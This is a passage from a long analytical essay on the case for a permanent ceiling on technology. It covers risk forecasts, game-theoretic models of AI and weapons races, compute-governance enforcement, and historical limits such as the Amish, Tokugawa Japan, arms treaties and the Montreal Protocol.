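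Clancy bases his estimate of the danger on a 2022 forecasting tournament with 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts, of whom 14 specialised in biosecurity. He infers that engineered pandemics would kill an extra 0.0021 percent of people a year if the superforecasters are right, and 0.0385 percent if the biosecurity experts are. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 percent of humanity in 2021, so the superforecasters' figure is equivalent to one more such year every 48 years, and the biosecurity experts' figure to one every two and a half years.

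Clancy worked out two versions of the model. In the simple one, health gains continue at a steady rate, and in the one he prefers, they shrink as more people reach old age.

| | Simple version | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Return on a dollar of science, no new danger | 331 | 69 |
| Return with superforecasters' mortality | 326 | 68 |
| Return with experts' mortality | 239 | 48 |
| Extra yearly mortality at which science breaks even | 0.15% | 0.13% |

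On these figures, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as the gift. Both groups' mortality forecasts are far below the break-even level. Assuming that the danger begins next year instead of in 15 years makes little difference.

Extinction changes the answer. Clancy infers a yearly extinction risk of about one in 625,000 from the superforecasters and one in 4,375 from the experts, roughly 140 times higher. In his preferred version, the benefits of a year of science work out at about 11 days, or 0.03 years, of the whole world's present well-being. Accepting a one in 625,000 chance of losing the long-run future is worthwhile as long as that future is worth less than

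0.03 × 625,000 ≈ 19,000 years

of the world as it is now. On the experts' figures, the benefits shrink to about eight days because fewer people survive to enjoy them, and the limit falls to 95 years. Most people who expect civilisation to last would then want to delay science.

A delay is still very different from a ceiling. In the model, AI or some other upheaval can end the time of perils even while academic science makes no progress. A general ceiling would prevent that too, and would give up the gains from every later year of science instead of just one.

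Clancy gives two more reasons why faster science might not add to the risk. The necessary discoveries may already be published, in which case a pause would come too late. Scientists may also respond quickly once the threat is obvious, as they did to AIDS and Covid-19, so faster research would also end the danger sooner. He puts the chance that the experts are right at 25 percent, and the chance that each of these two reasons is wrong at 50 percent. Multiplying the three gives about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

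He declines to weigh that 6 percent against the value of the future, but the calculation is simple. A 6 percent chance that the experts' extinction rate is correct gives the same expected risk as knowing the rate is about one in 70,000. If we ignore the cases in which faster science makes people safer, this risk favours delay if the future is worth more than about 2,100 years of the present world. Trusting the optimistic forecasters therefore doesn't settle the question unless one is very sure they are right.

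### How the forecasters have done since

Clancy preferred the superforecasters partly because participants who best predicted what others would say tended to expect less risk. He also suspected that the experts were pessimistic about risks in general. The third of participants most worried about AI gave natural disasters such as asteroid impacts a 0.14 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not change each other's views much in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

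The tournament's first results favour neither side. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. More accurate participants did not hold consistently different views about extinction from less accurate ones. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent.

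That pattern has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. Specialists underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

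Studies of AI and biology support both sides. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. The median expert thought that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent once AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of virology troubleshooting. Most of the panel expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

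People underestimated what AI could do in a written test, but they overestimated how much the AI of 2025 would help a beginner in the laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial in which 153 novices attempted three tasks involved in building a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2 percent finished all three, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists, who had expected 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without it, were furthest off.

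Clancy is guessing when he gives even odds that science still affects the danger, and also when he gives the superforecasters a weight of 3 in 4. Lowering that weight to 1 in 2 halves the break-even future to about 1,000 years. His model also leaves out the other dangers of technology. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups in the tournament thought biological risks less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. Clancy set AI aside because companies, not universities, drive its progress. That is reasonable for a study of science funding, but a general ceiling would cover AI too. Opinion on AI is just as divided. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the 25 percent chance of extinction in the next few decades given by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, with experts' 2 percent chance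 of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

### What survivors can learn from the past

The historical objection depends on past dates being a fair sample, but only survivors can look back on them. Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. Technology is harmless in half of them, and in the other half it had an even chance of killing everyone by now. People in the 750 surviving worlds all see the same good record, but a third of those worlds are the dangerous kind. Counted this way, survival is some evidence of safety, because the dangerous share fell from a half to a third. Some philosophers think it is no evidence at all, because nobody could have observed anything else. The record of smaller disasters does not have this problem, because there would be survivors to remember a war or an engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity. There has been none since 1945.

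But 80 years is a short time to look for a rare event. If such a disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 45 percent chance of going 80 years without one. Ord's point that humanity has had few generations of rapid progress applies here too.

Even a perfect record supports the next step much more than all later steps. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for learning from repeated trials, says that after n successes in a row, the chance that the next m trials all succeed is

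(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If all 22 decades from 1800 to 2020 count as successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 23/24 (96 percent) chance that the next decade will also go well, but only a 23/45 (51 percent) chance that the next 22 all will. The rule assumes that the decades are alike and that people know nothing else about them. Under those assumptions, the past is a good argument against a ceiling at today's level, but it does little to show that no ceiling will ever be needed.

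Recent decades may also differ from earlier ones. Until recently, societies tried out technology separately, and when one society failed, others carried on and could learn from its failure. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but it never crossed the Atlantic. An engineered virus released today could reach every continent within weeks.

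## Getting many actors to stop and stay stopped

If an engineered virus can reach every continent, a ceiling that most countries observe does little to protect them from a country that breaks it. Premise 3 is that some arrangement can hold all the relevant actors to the limit. The premise can be false even if they all agree that the limit is in the right place.

### The temptation to develop alone

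Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to develop a dangerous technology. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival refrains | Rival develops |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Develop | 5 | 1 |

Each state does better by developing, whatever its rival does. If the rival refrains, developing yields 5 instead of 3, and if the rival develops, it yields 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore develop and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty does not solve it, because each state still gains by breaking the treaty.

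Restraint becomes possible if the states face the same choice again and again. Suppose each refrains until the other develops, and then develops in every later round. Let w be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. Refraining forever is worth 3/(1 − w), while breaking the limit is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round. Refraining is at least as good when

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

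If developing alone pays 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 17/19, or 0.89.

A round lasts as long as it takes the other side to discover the breach. A state that discounts the future by 5 percent a year weights what happens in ten years at about 0.6. If its rival would take ten years to discover a secret programme, the state would not start one for a prize of 5, but for a prize of 20 it would start one unless it expected discovery within about two years. Permanent punishment is also a crude threat, since it harms the punisher too, and a single false alarm would end the restraint for good.

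Some technologies might give whoever breaks the limit a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other actors, leaving no later round in which to punish the breaker. If breaking the limit brings this advantage with probability q, and the winner then keeps the payoff of 5 forever, the breaker's long-run average is 1 + 4q. This exceeds 3 when q is above 50 percent, however patient the state is. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument about superintelligent AI in 2024, in a passage quoted in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. He thought any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy.

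Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the leader in AI would get such an advantage. Rivals could steal its software, or sabotage or attack its data centres. Rapid development would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system, in which case nobody would hold the advantage. They do not consider these points conclusive, but q could be well below 50 percent.

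### When the danger reaches the developer

Now suppose the technology is so dangerous to its own developer that developing alone is worth only 2. Each state should then do whatever it expects its rival to do, because refraining is worth 3 and developing 2 if the rival refrains, while developing is worth 1 and refraining 0 if the rival develops. Mutual restraint and mutual development can each last, but both states prefer mutual restraint.

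This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry traces the fable to Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Neither is tempted to abandon a reliable partner, but it is hard to know whether a partner is reliable.

With these payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the payoff for developing alone were 2.5, that threshold would rise to 67 percent. Larger groups need far more trust. If ten states take part and any one of them can spoil the result by developing the technology, each of the other nine must be about 93 percent likely to refrain for there to be an even chance that they all will.

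One state visibly refraining first helps in an assurance game, because its rival then does best to refrain too, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival would take the opportunity to develop alone.

### Is it really a race?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has criticised the habit of assuming that AI development is an arms race. In her simplest arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10. If that chance is p, building alone is worth

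9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p.

Refraining together is worth 0, so building alone is better than that only when the danger, p, is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each player should copy the other's choice, and above 90 percent nobody should build. The numbers are made up, as Grace says, but they show that believing the danger is serious can turn the arms race into an assurance game. Trust may still be hard to achieve, because at a danger of 50 percent each player should refrain only if it is at least 80 percent confident that the other will.

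*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more general condition. Let W be the gain from winning and D the loss from catastrophe. Building alone is tempting only if the chance of catastrophe is below

W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm from losing the race does not affect the threshold here, because an actor cannot lose if its rival has not entered.

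A commenter on the essay replied that a leader might see advanced AI as the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely, which would make W much larger. With the figures in Bostrom's simplest model, success adds 1,360 years to a life and failure takes away 40, so the threshold is 97 percent. A leader who reasoned that way would hardly ever find refraining attractive.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. Everyone suffers it no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when each player decides when to deploy. This conflicts with Grace's argument less than it seems to. If a rival is going to build anyway and a player adds no danger by building too, that player faces the same shared loss whether or not it builds. But if the rival would refrain, the loss happens only if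 the player builds, so it does deter. The danger therefore gives each side a reason to keep an agreement it trusts, but little reason to stay out of a race that has already started.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing can itself cause a race, by convincing rivals that they must hurry. In their revised payoffs, a player who races alone gets 3, the same as when neither side races, so they say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. They ask readers not to rely on the exact numbers, but with those numbers a player with any doubt that the rival will refrain would still do better to race, since a player who refrains alone gets 0 and one who races against a racer gets 1. A stable agreement would need something more, such as a penalty for racing.

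Which game the players are in depends on their beliefs about the danger, and these beliefs may differ. In Grace's example, a state that puts the danger at 20 percent will build whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the danger at 50 percent would prefer that neither build, but it should build too if it expects the first state to.

### One optimist is enough

Disagreement about the danger can break a limit even when nobody is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who all want what is best for everyone. Each can go ahead alone, and each may misjudge whether that would be good. If a harmful project tempts each of N actors with probability p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

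1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten actors each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them will. The most optimistic actor decides for everybody, even though the group's average judgment may be quite accurate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Perhaps four governments shared the secret of its design until the late 1970s, when staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing harm.

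For a permanent ceiling, the chance of a breach grows with time as well as with the number of actors. If the ten actors reconsider every decade, and their mistakes are independent each time, the chance that all of them hold back for a century is 0.6 percent. Real mistakes are less independent, since governments read the same research and may all be wrong together. Shared mistakes make a breach less likely, but they also make people less likely to notice if the ceiling itself is a mistake.

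Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors could share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting when many others could also act, or agree to follow a majority vote. If the ten actors' errors are independent, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to go ahead is about three in a million. A vote therefore almost eliminates the risk of going ahead through honest error, but only if the losing side obeys the result.

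The same arithmetic applies to lifting a ceiling. If the ten actors must agree unanimously to raise the limit, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good proposal, there is a 40 percent chance that somebody blocks it. Requiring unanimity prevents one reckless member from raising the limit alone, but it can also let one overly cautious member block a good proposal.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves. Much progress came from dissidents who did what most of their contemporaries opposed, so a habit of deferring to the majority might have done more harm than good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones, and that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority for other reasons. The objection is persuasive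 for ideas that others can reject or correct later. It is much weaker for an act that could kill everyone, because one bad case could outweigh all the good ones.

### What racing does to safety

If a limit fails, the danger depends partly on how the developers then behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

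A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also adds ε/n to the team's chance of causing a disaster. The two effects balance at

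s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, they imply the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
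| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows its rival is close behind has the most reason to cut corners. Inspectors who reveal how far each country has got make it easier to trust an agreement on a ceiling, but they could make the race more dangerous if the agreement collapses. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy, on the other hand, makes trust harder to build.

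*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

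An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 100, and that otherwise the winner gains 20. Even the winner then expects 10 − 50 = −40 from AGI's arrival. But if other firms will build it anyway, a firm expects −50 if it stays out and −47.5 if it enters with a quarter chance of winning. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

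This also explains how a company can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on development. If one firm credibly commits to going more slowly, its rivals may slow down too, which may leave them all better off. Restricting firms' resources is less reliable. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because they use part of the extra on safety.

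Neither model includes the option of agreeing on a permanent stop. But their results suggest that a ceiling is easier to negotiate among a few friendly developers than among many hostile ones, and that a failed ceiling is more dangerous if the number of developers grew while it was in place.

### How a limit wears out

The number of actors able to carry out a forbidden project is likely to grow even if nobody breaks the rules. As knowledge in neighbouring fields spreads and equipment gets cheaper, a company or small group can afford a project that once only a superpower could. Suppose a project costs $1 billion today and its cost halves every two years, falling to about $31 million after ten years and $1 million after twenty. If the number of actors who can afford it rises from 10 to 100, and each still has a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does rises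 from 40 percent to more than 99 percent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about using threats to stop AI development. An attack on a large data centre can halt the project inside it, but better algorithms and chips would eventually let others manage without one. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

Better algorithms can also cause a sudden jump in ability when a limit lapses. If they halve the computing power needed for a given ability every two years, a limit on that ability has to cut the permitted computing power 32-fold over ten years. If the limit then ends, developers can use ten years of better algorithms at full scale, along with any chips that manufacturers have stockpiled. Society would face in a few months the changes it would otherwise have met over a decade. A temporary pause carries this risk because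 it is meant to end, and a permanent halt carries it too if it might fail.

A general ceiling could avoid both problems by stopping the related research as well, but somebody would then have to police research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to do that, including whistleblowers, automatic reviews of computer code and sting operations. It also identifies features of AI research that affect how hard it is to police, such as the need for computing power to test ideas and the small number of people who can advance the field. Mathematics and basic chemistry would be harder to police because many people can do them with ordinary equipment.

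A limit also has to outlast the people who wanted it. Erasmatazz's *Refutatio* (2025), an essay on a personal website, imagines a planet that bans hasty technology, where a discontented faction secretly develops it and uses it to dominate everyone else. In a second scenario, people ban all progress after a war with machines, but centuries later their descendants quarrel and one side starts inventing weapons again. Both scenarios are fictional. The faction in the first succeeds because nobody notices what it is doing, and how likely that is depends on inspection.

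### Catching and punishing a breach

The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the agency combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Inspectors could visit data centres in the same way today, but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore expects that, until remote monitoring is good enough, AI chips would need inspectors permanently on site or would have to stay switched off.

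Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping known sites from breaking the rules, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden sites. They think the first two are feasible, because power cuts can shut down a known site and new chips come from a very concentrated industry. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors.

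Finding hidden sites is harder. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling plants large enough for satellites to see. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

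These figures do not account for deliberate hiding, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than public researchers can. Still, the figures show how quickly a limit could become too hard for inspectors to enforce. If the permitted amount of computing has to fall 32-fold in ten years, a rule that at first applies to sites with 10,000 chips will by the end apply to sites with about 300. Other technologies may be too hard to detect from the start, because a small biology laboratory, for example, lacks the cooling towers that help inspectors find large computing sites.

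Detection deters violations only if violators are punished. In the prisoner's dilemma where developing alone yields 5 and mutual restraint yields 3, a sanction deters if its size times the chance of detection is more than the difference of 2. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the sanction must be larger than 4. If developing alone yields 20, it must be larger than 34. Sanctions also have to take effect before the violator finishes, since nobody can impose them on a state that has gained a decisive advantage. They also hurt the countries that impose them, so each would prefer to leave the job to others.

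States could threaten sabotage or missile strikes instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that one side might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a forbidden system was inside, which could lead to nuclear war. They prefer agreements that make breaking the rules a greater burden than keeping them, so that cautious developers have the competitive advantage.

Such an agreement need not include everyone at first. If the leading countries are ten years ahead of the rest, an agreement among them alone can stop the frontier from advancing for about ten years, until the others catch up. If the members control the chip industry, they could extend that time by refusing to supply outsiders, though this would also encourage outsiders to build their own factories. If the agreement leaves out a country near the frontier, it may do little except give that country the lead. Partial agreements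 are therefore better at supporting a pause than a permanent halt.

### The danger of the enforcer

A permanent global ceiling would need an authority that could stop every state, company and small group indefinitely. Critics object that this authority could become a lasting tyranny. Bostrom illustrates thorough policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear at all times. An honest government might use it only to catch people making weapons, but a later one could use it to find its critics.

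A world tyranny could be unusually hard to end. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that totalitarian states have weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. A world government would have no such neighbours. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was only 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 percent if it falls to one. A ceiling might make the problem worse, since no new invention could help people organise against the government.

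Suppose a world government raises the chance of a lasting tyranny by 25 percentage points, and the ceiling it enforces lowers the chance of extinction by 20 points. Both figures are guesses. Under these assumptions, having a world government enforce the ceiling is worthwhile only if such a tyranny is less than 80 percent as bad as extinction.

Defenders of limits reply that enforcement doesn't require a world government. The IAEA has no army and does not watch private citizens. A limit on AI could similarly focus on chip factories and large data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe methods for checking what a chip has computed without revealing private data. This is a good answer for a narrow limit on a technology that needs large facilities. It weakens as the facilities shrink, because inspectors who once visited a few hundred sites would have to search ordinary buildings. It is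 weakest for a ceiling on technology as a whole, which would apply to every workshop and laboratory.

They can also reply that unlimited progress may lead to tyranny too. If advanced AI can give its owner a decisive advantage, the winner of a race to build it could rule the world without any treaty. A ceiling would prevent that if the enforcer also obeyed it. An authority that kept the forbidden technology, perhaps claiming to need it to catch offenders, would combine the danger of a powerful enforcer with the danger of a technological monopoly.

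States could make a tyranny harder to establish by dividing control of the inspectors among rival governments, or by letting the authority's powers expire unless most members renew them every ten years. But both measures would also make the ceiling easier to remove. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the ceiling would more likely than not be gone within seventy years.

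## Cases in which a technology was held back

Some limits on technology have lasted much longer than seventy years. *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015), by the historian Steven Nolt, describes how Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s and disconnected them in 1910, after gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels. Many congregations of the Amish, a Christian group in North America, still keep telephones out of the house. Governments and scientists have also held back particular technologies. To compare these cases, it helps to ask how many actors had to obey the limit, how anyone would notice a breach, what people could use instead, and how long the limit lasted.

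### Amish congregations

The Amish have no central authority on technology. Each congregation, or church district, reviews its rules twice a year before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The rules are mostly unwritten and differ from place to place. Old Order Amish may not own cars, televisions or personal computers, or take electricity from public power lines, according to Elizabethtown College, which has a research centre on such groups.

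Congregations make many of their decisions informally between reviews. A district may forbid telephones in the home without saying how far away a shared one has to be. Some members then move a phone from the end of the lane to a workshop beside the house, and after a few months or years the congregation either accepts this or asks them to move it back.

According to Nolt, the Amish worry most about technology that makes people independent of one another, which is why many will hire a non-Amish driver but will not own a car. They treated mobile phones similarly. Amish builders started using them in the early 1990s, and opposition grew once the phones could connect to the internet. Some districts then had members exchange them for a cordless phone that works over the mobile network but cannot send texts or go online. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*,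 describes another substitute, a deliberately bulky phone that building crews share and power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter.

Neighbours can easily see a car in the yard, but not a smartphone in a pocket. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone against their church's rules. She thinks this reflects a freedom to adapt more than hypocrisy. Still, their owning phones suggests that small, private devices are hard to limit even in a community where everyone knows everyone else.

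The Amish way of life is sustainable for those who choose it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish live in 3,285 districts, and that their number doubles about every 20 years. At least 85 percent of their children join the church as adults.

The Amish depend heavily on people who do not share their limits. Outsiders drive them, buy their furniture and make their batteries and machine tools. Members of one very strict group in New York State will not speak into a telephone, so they ask their neighbours to make calls for them. The Amish limit what they own and use, while technology in the society around them keeps advancing. Anyone who dislikes the rules can also leave for that society, as up to 15 percent of their children do. A worldwide ceiling could not work this way, because there would be no outside society to depend on or leave for.

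### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, wrote that the Japanese adopted firearms in the sixteenth century, made excellent ones and used them to win battles, but gave them up for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called it "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In a passage that the Nippon Foundation quotes, Perrin said Japan should be a model for controlling nuclear weapons. He also thought its example proved that a no-growth economy was compatible with a prosperous and civilised life. Richard Watt, in *a giant step back* (1979), enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

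Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarises their findings. The 1588 order to disarm the peasants dealt mainly with who could carry swords. People of every class owned guns under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to protect their crops.

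The Japanese mostly gave up using guns against each other. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, even during protests. Villages kept track of licensed guns, and one village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. Japan's strict modern gun law comes instead from the disarmament that the Allied occupiers ordered after 1945.

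Perrin was partly right about innovation. Galindo García (2026) estimates in *Tools and regalia* that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation, but most were old. The government controlled the gunsmiths, and output in the manufacturing centre of Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 by the end of the century. The Japanese knew of the flintlock, a better firing mechanism, from 1643, but it never spread. Gun technology therefore stood still for about two centuries, although this was partly a side effect of peace.

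The shoguns could safely do this because they had no serious enemy at home or abroad. Mill's warning that a country must not fall far behind its neighbours became relevant in 1853, when American warships arrived, and the Japanese soon began to rearm. Farming and crafts had kept developing, so even Japan did not put a ceiling on technology in general.

### Treaties on weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 tried to stop a whole class of weapons worldwide. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. The treaty has no formal inspection system (Pandora Report, *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention*, 2025). A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Cross (2021) writes that American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to accept inspections on its territory,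 and that the American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and at about the same time began greatly expanding its secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest of its kind. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. The United States and Britain formally protested in May 1990. According to a slide presentation by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, when a senior scientist from the programme delivered the official denial to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister said he knew none of it was true.

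President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention, about twenty years after the breach began. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the programme's civilian branch. The official documents are still secret. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed. It could do so with little loss of security because it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but continued its programme, so a good substitute was evidently not enough to make both sides stop.

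The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, and the technology it covers keeps changing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover risks from AI and threats to agriculture.

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect than secret laboratories. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and moved their tests underground. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force, but only North Korea announced a test between 1999 and 2025. Earthquake sensors around the world detected all six of its explosions. The major powers gave up little by stopping, because states had by then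 carried out about 2,000 tests and could use computer simulations to maintain their existing weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits how many states have nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do now. Alliances helped, because countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons instead of building their own. International inspectors also made cheating harder, though they missed a secret Iraqi programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003.

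Whether this counts as success depends on how many failures the world can tolerate. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, reports in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. That is a good record if each additional nuclear power makes the world somewhat more dangerous, but even one state building it would be too many if the technology could end civilisation the first time anybody built it. The treaty also did not stop the nuclear powers from designing better warheads and missiles.

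### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful worldwide limit on a technology. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Every country has joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 percent.

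Giving up CFCs took little sacrifice because people wanted cold food and working spray cans, and did not care which gas made them possible. Chemical companies could sell replacements, and a fund paid for by rich countries covered much of the cost to poorer ones. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing suppliers and customers, whereas in an arms race the risk usually falls on countries that hold back.

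Cheating still happened, but atmospheric measurements revealed it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action, and emissions soon fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of cheating because damage depends on the total amount of gas.

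The main replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members agreed to cut those as well. They could do so because chemists had by then developed other refrigerants. A general ceiling on technology in 1987 would have left people to choose between the ozone layer and refrigeration, or at best kept them on the first replacements.

### Limits that scientists set

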